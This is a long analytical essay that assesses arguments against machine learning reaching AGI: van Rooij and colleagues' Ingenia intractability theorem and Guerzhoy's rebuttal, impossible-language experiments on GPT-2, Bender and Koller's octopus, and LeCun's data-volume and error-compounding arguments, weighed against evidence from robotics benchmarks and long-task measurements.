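A transformer with enough chain of thought can express anything that a computer can do, so an important question is whether training could find the right weights. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit attempt to prove that no learning method could. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like system by machine learning.

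Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a program for it exists, but they deny that anyone could find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. If their theorem proves what they say it does, it supports claim (d) from the first section, that no system that learns from data will become AGI, whatever its architecture.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

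Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples of human behavior as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s with a behavior b that a person showed in it, and both are strings of bits. A situation has at most n bits. From these examples, Dr. Ingenia has to produce a program A, no longer than a limit K, that behaves at least roughly as people do:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains the ones that a person might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do when the situation is drawn from D, the distribution of human examples. |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of choosing a behavior at random. If a person might show 5 of 1,000 possible behaviors, random choice succeeds 0.5% of the time.

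The program has to beat blind choice by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n³. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which can be equally small.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and deliberately make it easy. The data contain no errors, a good enough program is guaranteed to exist, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one that nobody has invented. They argue that if the problem is intractable even then, the real one, with messy internet data, must be at least as hard. "Intractable" here means that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n.

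### The reduction

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and knows that one of these statements is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

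The task is to decide which of the two statements is true. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the extra term in the second statement is 1/2^100, so no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. This means it is at least as hard as SAT and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

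Now suppose that someone had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behavior it calls for, and set K equal to k. Blind choice is then right half the time.
2. Run M on samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
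5. If the best program clearly beats 1/2, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce something better than chance within a reasonable number of runs. If no short program beats chance, M can't produce anything that does. The procedure would therefore be a fast randomized method for an NP-hard problem, and it would almost always be right. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, though they haven't proved it. The 3-SAT algorithms with which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't contradict this belief, because their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

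### From the theorem to AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They call such systems decoys, which impress casual users but fail careful tests. They say the same of systems meant to have a single broad ability, such as language, reasoning or perception. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

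They also say that today's systems fail even the low standard in the theorem, which is hard to believe. A reply of ten characters, at eight bits each, can be any of 2^80 strings, or about 10^24. Even if a million of them would pass as something a person might say, a random choice would succeed only about once in 10^18 tries. A chatbot that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France does far better than chance.

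Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. But then it establishes nothing definite about any particular level of complexity, because the proof doesn't give the n at which learning becomes infeasible.

### Two meanings of D

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a more basic flaw. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

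In the description of AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behavior, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided only that a fast program can generate samples from it. A method for learning human behavior doesn't have to work on those samples. M might be excellent at learning from people but useless on Hirahara's bit strings. The procedure above would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction.

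The appendix to the proof assumes that M learns "regardless of the distribution". The proof works under that assumption, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s, and it doesn't establish whether human abilities in particular can be learned quickly.

Guerzhoy shows how little the proof depends on human behavior by replacing that behavior with a simple task, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Every step of the proof stays the same, so it would imply that this task is intractable too, although it is easy to learn. The same substitution works for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. The argument therefore fails the requirement to be consistent with what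 machines have already done.

The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the worst case is. SAT is hard in general, but formulas in which every condition involves at most two variables are easy to solve. Likewise, the theorem shows only that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. Whether any method fails on human behavior depends on what that behavior is like, and it has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language.

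This also undermines the claim that the real problem is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's job easier by supplying perfect data and setting a low standard, but they made it much harder by requiring the method to work on every distribution that a fast program can generate.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behavior is learnable in feasible time, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. He thinks a better proof of intractability is conceivable, but he sees serious barriers to one.

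A proof about human behavior needs a mathematical definition of it, and nobody has one. The definition "anything a fast program can generate" is much too broad, since it includes speaking in random syllables. Someone might argue instead that human behavior is almost arbitrary, because people can do almost anything. Guerzhoy says a proof of this would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't give one.

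Even a perfect definition would leave a difficulty in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human behavior. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would immediately solve AI-by-Learning for human beings. Dr. Ingenia can't use this method, because nobody knows what to print. But its existence means that the problem can be hard, in complexity theory's sense, only if the learner must handle a range of ways people might have behaved. A repaired proof would have to specify that range and show why a learner couldn't know enough in advance to narrow it down.

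One could also try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behavior that no method can learn. Messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used only once, are an example. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the pad, but neither could another person, and nobody would ask it of an AGI. If the data include the pad, the task becomes easy. Similarly, a long calculation may be hard to learn from questions and answers alone but easy to learn from examples that show the working, and the data may also contain code for the procedure. The repaired proof would need a part of human behavior that matters for general intelligence and stays unlearnable even with such help.

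The last barrier is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. The "no free lunch" theorems show why every learner needs one. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for six of the eight possible strings of three bits and has to predict the other two. If the four ways to fill in the missing answers are equally likely, every strategy gets one of the two right on average, even betting against whatever pattern has held so far. Learning beats guessing only when some patterns are more likely than others and the learner favors those.

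Convolutional neural networks, for example, apply the same small filters all over an image. This bias suits photographs, because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. A proof that nothing can learn human behavior would have to cover every bias that might suit the task, including ones nobody has thought of. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good bias for it, but says that this wouldn't make the task mathematically impossible.

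Children are also a problem for the theorem, because they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, and a theorem that covered every way of learning human behavior would cover them. Evolution may have given children a head start, but that head start is an inductive bias, and van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia to use any method, including one with the same bias.

### The 2026 restatement

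Guest and van Rooij restated their position in a 2026 article, where they warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. In the main text, they rely on the theorem again and don't address the two meanings of D.

The article also compares AI models to tide tables, which predict the tides without explaining them. People could make such predictions long before they could explain the tides. The comparison is a good reason not to mistake a successful predictor for a theory of how people think, but it gives no reason to expect the predictor to fail, since a sailor can rely on a good tide table.

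Van Rooij and colleagues' best defense is probably their 2024 argument that human intelligence has no fixed domain. A person can play chess, work out why their opponent left angrily, and use the scene years later in a novel. If people can apply any belief to any new problem, perhaps their behavior is as varied as the proof requires. The 2026 article adds that the computational models of reasoning, planning and communication that researchers have analyzed are either tractable but narrow, or general but intractable.

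People can attempt any problem, but they can't always solve it. Someone who studied thousands of Hirahara's bit strings would normally find no pattern and would guess or give up. To behave like a human here, a model would only have to learn to do the same, which is much easier than learning the hidden pattern. The record of the models that researchers have analyzed is a reason for pessimism about models of those kinds, but concluding that no tractable general model can exist repeats the step from "no known method" to "no possible method" that Rapaport criticized in Landgrebe and Smith.

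### What evolution did without a model to copy

The third section described Guerzhoy's argument that human evolution counts against claims of intractability, unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky. The argument assumes that minds are entirely physical (physicalism) and that a computer could simulate the relevant physics without taking exponentially longer than nature did.

Neither assumption is certain, but van Rooij and colleagues cannot easily reject the first, because they accept that thought is computation. Luck is harder to rule out. Guerzhoy notes that there may be a selection effect, because people can wonder about the origin of minds only in a place where minds have appeared. Our own existence would then be weak evidence that minds are likely to appear.

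Evolution also differs from Dr. Ingenia in that it had no human behavior to imitate. It kept whatever survived and reproduced. So even a repaired theorem about matching human behavior would not automatically cover a process that rewards success, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Most definitions of AGI are about how well a system performs, and a system could do every job in an office without making the choices a person would make. Rewarding success might still not work in feasible time.

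### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Researchers have tested a claim about transformers' inductive bias for language, though nobody knows how to test whether they have the right bias for general intelligence. In a 2023 essay in The New York Times, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that systems such as ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Chomsky holds that people are born with a capacity to learn only certain kinds of language. In human languages, for example, grammar depends on how words group into phrases, and no known language has a rule like "put the negative particle three words after the verb". A learner that acquired a language with such a rule as easily as English would not share the human bias.

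Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* with GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights. They trained it from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words of English, and on altered versions of the same text. For each version, they trained five models with different random starting points.

| Version | What happens to each sentence | Result |
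|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | The tokens go into a new random order every time | Hardest to predict |
| Fixed shuffle | All sentences of the same length get the same scrambled order | Next hardest |
| Local shuffle | A fixed scrambling within groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Easier, especially with small groups |
| Reversal | All or part of the sentence runs backward | Fairly close to English |
| Hop | A marker for the verb's ending moves four words or tokens to the right | Very close to English |

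"Mission: Impossible Language Models" trained GPT-2 models on English and altered versions of it, then measured how well each model predicted 10,000 test sentences in its own language. In each group of languages, the easiest to predict was normal English or a lightly marked version of it. The hop languages use a counting rule. In one, the marker S for a singular verb comes four words after the verb, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". GPT-2 learned where to expect the marker, but learned this better when the marker came directly after the verb.

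Kallini and colleagues also replaced the models' internal activity for a singular subject with that for a plural one, to find where in the model this changed the predicted marker. The models trained on the three marker languages all handled agreement in the same way, but the one trained on the English-like version reached nearly 100% on this test earlier, after about 1,500 training steps. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias toward information locality, meaning that it learns more easily when words that help predict each other are close together.

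Critics replied that some of these languages were unfair tests. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the ones that were hard to learn were random or more complex, and that GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English. The criticism is right about the random shuffle, which has no word order to learn, but less convincing about reversal. Reversing a sentence loses no information, so an ideal predictor would do equally well in both directions, and any gap must come from the learner, though the gap was small. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the hop languages change two things at once, because they make the marker's position depend on counting and also move the marker farther from its verb.

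Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compared GPT-2 small with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. One of their invented languages reversed every sentence. The other added "NOT" at the beginning of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of one with an odd number. These were GPT-2's final losses, where lower is better:

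| Training text | Normal English | "NOT" placed by word count | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

On the simple sentences, loss was about twice as high for both invented languages as for English. On BabyLM, reversal still raised the loss by 26%, but the counting rule made almost no difference. The LSTMs did about equally well on all three languages. This suggests that the bias comes from the transformer's design and not from statistical learning in general. But Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition, so chance could explain some of the differences.

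*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, September 2025) seems to support Chomsky. It tested eight trained models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, on 50 sentences of each of several kinds. One ordinary sentence was "John was craving a glass of cold water", and its altered versions ended in "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" and "cold laptops". If a model's probabilities reveal its knowledge of grammar, the ungrammatical "water cold" version should have been the least probable. Instead, all eight models assigned lower probabilities to sentences like the one about laptops than to the ungrammatical ones. Seven assigned sentences like the one about tears roughly the same probability as the ungrammatical ones, and the eighth assigned them a lower probability.

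The result is a good reason not to treat low probability as a sign of bad grammar. But it is weak evidence for Chomsky's charge, because a good predictor of text should assign a low probability to "glasses of laptops". All eight models also gave lower probabilities to the ungrammatical sentences than to the ordinary ones. Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of grammatical error, putting the adjective after the noun, and that this order is correct in Spanish, which may have been in the models' training data. They also did not train models on an impossible language, so the experiment provides little evidence about what transformers learn easily.

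Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, provide stronger evidence for Chomsky's side. They extended Kallini and colleagues' method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). It learned the real language more easily than the locally shuffled version in eight of nine cases, as Kallini and colleagues would predict. But when they reversed whole sentences, or swapped the first and third words, the real language was no easier to learn in seven of nine.

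Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. They reply, reasonably, that a real bias shouldn't disappear because of such choices, so the evidence for a human-like preference in GPT-2 looks fragile. It is unknown whether much larger models would show such a preference, since all these experiments trained small ones.

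Which side is right matters less for AGI than the argument over Chomsky suggests. Backward Italian keeps nearly all the regularities of Italian, and the two are very similar compared with all the ways of arranging tokens, so a model that learns both equally well isn't free of bias. People may also be able to learn such languages. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by two of Kallini's co-authors, points out that volunteers in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Critics can answer that the volunteers' brains processed the two differently, but that is a difference in mechanism, and being able to learn an impossible language doesn't make a learner less general.

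The amount of data is a more serious difference. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* says that language models need many orders of magnitude more language than children do. Children evidently have a better bias for learning language, or they get something from their surroundings that text leaves out. Developers can make up the difference for English because people have written so much of it. They would need either a better bias or another source of experience for a skill that few people have recorded.

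## Text, the physical world and accumulating errors

A child learning to talk can see, touch and drop the things that people nearby are talking about, while a model trained only on text gets only the words. Some critics conclude that such a model can never learn what words mean, and LeCun concludes that it gets too little information about the physical world. He has also argued that better data would not be enough, because a model that writes one token at a time makes mistakes that build up until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong.

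### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus manages small talk well enough. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. But when a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

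Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which concerns something outside language. Form is the visible or audible part of language, such as marks on a page. They argue that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because the data contain only one side of the relation, however much text there is.

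This is a claim about meaning, and good performance can't easily refute it. Bender and Koller discuss models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who interprets every success this way can keep the claim about meaning whatever the models do, but the claim then no longer predicts that they will fail at anything.

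Bender and Koller also argue that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Their reason is that people constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorize. But the small networks trained on clock arithmetic learned a procedure that worked on sums that weren't in their training data.

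### Three plus five

Bender and Koller's prediction that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic, described in the third section, tested the claim about performance. They based it on only five attempts by GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". The model answered seven, six, ten and five, and once began a story without giving a number.

GPT-3 was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, trained only to predict text, and had over 200 times as many weights as the version of GPT-2 they had used. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, given worked examples in its prompt, got every two-digit addition in a test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Guerzhoy suggests that Bender and Koller may have mistaken a limitation caused by one model's size for a limitation of the method, or that something like a world model may be learnable from text after all.

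Their defenders could say that arithmetic is a poor test of grounding, the connection between words and things, because sums are relations between symbols. That is a reasonable objection, but Bender and Koller chose the test themselves. The bear is a better example, and GPT-2 did badly there too. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear and then run to the store. A present-day chatbot gives ordinary safety advice, probably because people have written so much about bears, whereas the octopus had heard only two people, who had apparently never discussed them.

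A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues comes closer to the octopus's situation. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The model learned to continue the lists with legal moves almost every time. The researchers could tell from its internal activity which squares were empty and which color occupied each of the others. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed color, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

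A transformer can learn something about the situation behind a text from the text alone. The position on an Othello board is an easy case because the list of moves determines it completely, whereas no collection of text determines where the cups are in someone's kitchen. A network trained only on lists of moves also learns nothing about the physical discs people play with, though it doesn't need to know about them to make legal moves.

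Bender and Koller's argument applies to any architecture trained only on form, not just transformers. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't learn to run a program, because it would never see what programs do. But they accept that tests stored with the code could supply some of that information, and that pairing text with photographs could help a model learn English. Developers now run the programs that a model writes and reward it when the results are correct. They also train models on images and video. So if the argument supports any of the claims in the first section, it supports claim (b), about training only on text.

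### Four years of seeing

LeCun's argument is about the amount of data. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He usually supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

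16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

The largest language models train on about 10^14 bytes of public text. A four-year-old child has taken in about as much data through the eyes, assuming 16,000 waking hours at 2 megabytes per second. Both assumptions are plausible. Sixteen thousand hours is 11 hours a day for four years, and 2 megabytes per second is one byte per second from each of about two million optic nerve fibers.

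But the two totals are nearly equal, so by this count the child hasn't received more data than the model. In an earlier version of the estimate, which Le (2025) records in *Model Distillation*, LeCun assumed ten bytes per fiber and about a tenth as much text, which made the child's total some 50 times larger than the model's. Other estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from 1 to 10 megabits per second. At those rates, the child would receive between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13 bytes, which is less than the text.

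LeCun can accept that a child and a language model take in about the same amount of data, because his main point is that text is scarce and slow to absorb. Even the smaller amount of text in the earlier version of his argument would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A child takes in a similar number of bytes in four years without trying, and much more video is available to learn from.

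But a byte of vision and a byte of text may carry very different amounts of useful information. By LeCun's count, an hour spent looking at a blank wall delivers 7.2 gigabytes, as much as a thousand copies of Shakespeare's complete works. He replies that a learner needs redundancy to teach itself by predicting one part of its input from another. He is right that nobody could learn anything from video in which no part helped to predict any other. This is a reason to think video is useful, but it doesn't make the two byte counts comparable. People have already condensed what they write. The sentence "Unsupported objects fall." takes 25 bytes. A baby may have to drop a spoon many times to learn the same thing, although the baby also learns how a falling spoon looks and sounds.

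A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* proposes including blind and deafblind people in such comparisons. People blind from birth get no pictures through the optic nerve, yet they develop general intelligence. An argument that general intelligence requires 10^14 bytes of vision would wrongly imply that they lack it. They can still hear, touch things and move around, so experience of the physical world might be necessary even though sight isn't. Showing this would require a different calculation, probably one that counts what a child does as well as what it senses.

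The same commenter says that the comparison should include the visual data that models such as Gemini 3 Pro are trained on. LeCun's calculation is a reason to expect problems in a model trained only on text, but not in a transformer trained on a million hours of video.

### World models and AMI Labs

Such a system exists, and LeCun helped to build it. He thinks an intelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its actions before it acts, which requires a world model. Language models can predict text by giving a probability to each token in a fixed vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Predicting one frame pixel by pixel wastes effort on details such as reflections. His design, JEPA, instead predicts an abstract summary of what comes next. TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) gives the example of a robot reaching for a cup on a crowded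 table. The robot has to predict how the cup will move relative to its gripper, but it can ignore how the light on the cup will change.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which has 1.2 billion weights, learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot data. It completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, using robot arms in two laboratories where it had not trained. This is impressive for so little robot data, and it supports LeCun's view that a system can learn something useful about acting by watching. But V-JEPA 2 had watched about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old is still much better at handling cups. Hours of video, like bytes, are evidently a poor measure of what a system knows about the world.

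LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is pursuing this approach. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* describes it as a research organization that doesn't expect to have a product to sell for around five years, so its success or failure will provide little evidence about the argument for some time.

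Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed that current world models are brittle. In October, LeCun and four co-authors proposed H-JEPA, a stack of world models in which the higher levels predict further ahead. The top level plans toward the goal, and its predictions become smaller goals for the level below.

Others who want world models disagree with LeCun about how to build them. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November, takes a scene and a written description of an action and predicts the change in an internal representation. It then turns the prediction into video so people can compare it with what really happens. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that Eric Xing, who leads the project, thinks text is valuable but not enough for practical skills,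 since nobody learns to swim from theory alone.

Xing is right about swimming, but the comparison doesn't show that a language model has no world model. When GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize observed it writing down the games' mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. That is a world model by the usual definition, although turn-based games on a grid are much easier to put into words than the behavior of water.

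### Language models with robot bodies

If text taught nothing about the physical world, language models should be useless at controlling robots. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot through ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves before they faced new room layouts and lighting.

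The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and that Astra also mastered a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. No model put a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they got only five dishes into the dishwasher. They had trouble grasping things. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers. In a separate test with a dish that the models knew to be fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

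These results are roughly what we would expect if text and pictures teach a lot about where things are and what to do with them, but little about how hard to squeeze them. The RoboDojo test shows the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average score, ahead of models made for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that its success came from tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled to insert tubes into a rack, and the specialized models had the opposite strengths.

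Some of the failures come from the connection between the model and the robot. In an experiment by Robocurve that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. After the researchers let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten and took four minutes, with no change to its weights. Anthropic likewise found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly and do much better when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot.

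A skeptic can fairly object that the controller then has the physical skill and the language model only gives it orders. This objection matters for a claim about language models alone, but less for (c), because many of the specialized controllers are transformers too. Google DeepMind reported in November that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept with one kind of job, far from a robot that could do the laundry in any house, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models built on language models can't handle physical objects.

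In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, one doctoral student told Understanding Robots that a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Another thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes and too big to run on board a robot. Astra does have to pause for seconds at a time before it moves. But speed and size are limits of present systems, and neither limit results from learning from text.

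Confident predictions about what robots can't learn have also failed. A roboticist told Scientific American that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence learned to do both with only cameras, after enough human demonstrations.

### One percent per token

LeCun's argument about errors would apply even to a model with perfect training data. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

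P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.99^1000, so only about one answer in 23,000 would be right. The chance of success halves every 69 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun says that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He thinks the solution is to stop generating text one token after another.

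The formula is correct if its assumptions are. Miranda (2026) lists them in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun's slide includes the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that he conceded in a 2024 interview that this is a strong assumption.

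Relaxing the assumptions changes the result enormously. These invented cases all start from a risk of 1%:

| What happens in a 1,000-token answer | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Every token carries the risk, and every error is fatal | 0.004% |
| Only 10 tokens are real decisions, and the rest are certain to be right | 90% |
| After an error, each further token has a 10% chance of repairing it | 91% |
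| A perfect checker examines each block of 10 tokens and allows three tries | 92% |

The third case is what Miranda calls a recoverable process. At each step, a model that is on track goes off with probability e, and a model that is off track comes back with probability r. In the long run, it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%, and making the answer longer hardly changes it.

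A language model can't take back a token it has written, but it can write "that's wrong" and try again. In a chain of thought, only the final answer has to be correct. An agent can also run its program, read the error message and edit the file. Developers train models to correct errors this way. For example, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, Thinking Machines trained the model with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks and reports that the model checks its work without being asked.

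One could defend the formula by counting only mistakes that a model cannot recover from. LeCun's definition of e as the chance of leaving the tree of correct answers allows this. But then almost no token in a long chain of thought would count as an error, because a correct answer can still follow nearly anything. So e would be tiny, and nobody could estimate it from how often models write something false.

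### Long tasks

Work that takes days is the obvious test of the formula. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens per line, a translation of similar length has over five million tokens, not counting the model's reasoning. With e = 0.01, the formula gives a chance of success of about 1 in 10^23,000. An even chance would require fewer than one fatal error per 7.7 million tokens.

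Models make mistakes far more often than that, so something must have corrected them. Mistakes are easier to find when translating between programming languages, because the compiler rejects many errors and the old program shows what the new one should do. The engineer may have caught others. A program of this size surely still has bugs, but it can be useful without being perfect. The port therefore shows that generating text token by token doesn't make a long task impossible when there is a way to find mistakes, though it doesn't show that a model working alone could do any job of the same length.

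Measurements across many tasks give LeCun's argument more support. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model's figure was about an hour. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure per minute of the task, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. At that constant risk, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would complete an eight-hour task once in 256 attempts on average.

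But the half-life keeps growing. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at more than ten hours, though the margin of error was very wide because the test had few tasks that long. With a half-life of ten hours, a model would complete the eight-hour task 57% of the time. LeCun is right that training can't bring the risk of error to zero, but people can't either, and no job of finite length requires it.

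His argument is about writing one word at a time, not about transformers in particular. It applies to an older kind of network that writes word by word, but not to a transformer like DiffusionGemma, which writes a whole block of text at once. It also applies to people, who write one word after another and finish books because they reread and revise. World models are open to the same objection, since a planner that looks far ahead has to feed each prediction back in to get the next one, and small errors can grow. H-JEPA's higher levels take longer steps, which should leave fewer chances for errors to grow.

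The remaining part of the argument concerns present systems on tasks where nothing reveals a mistake. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days, with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, so they stayed coherent beyond a few thousand tokens. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and their papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject". An agent can use a compiler to find out that its program is broken, but no comparable tool could have shown these agents on the first day that their idea was not worth six days of work.

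## Whether learning from past data can prepare a system for new situations

The agents in that six-day experiment could carry out research but had trouble finding ideas worth researching. People doubted that machines could have ideas of their own long before electronic computers existed. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

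Turing replied to Lovelace's claim in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought she had good reason to make it about the machine she knew, but that this didn't rule out other machines doing more. He also doubted that people are clearly original, since work that seems original may have grown out of what a teacher taught. Machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of instructions at once. He suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, an idea that Rapaport still considers worth trying.

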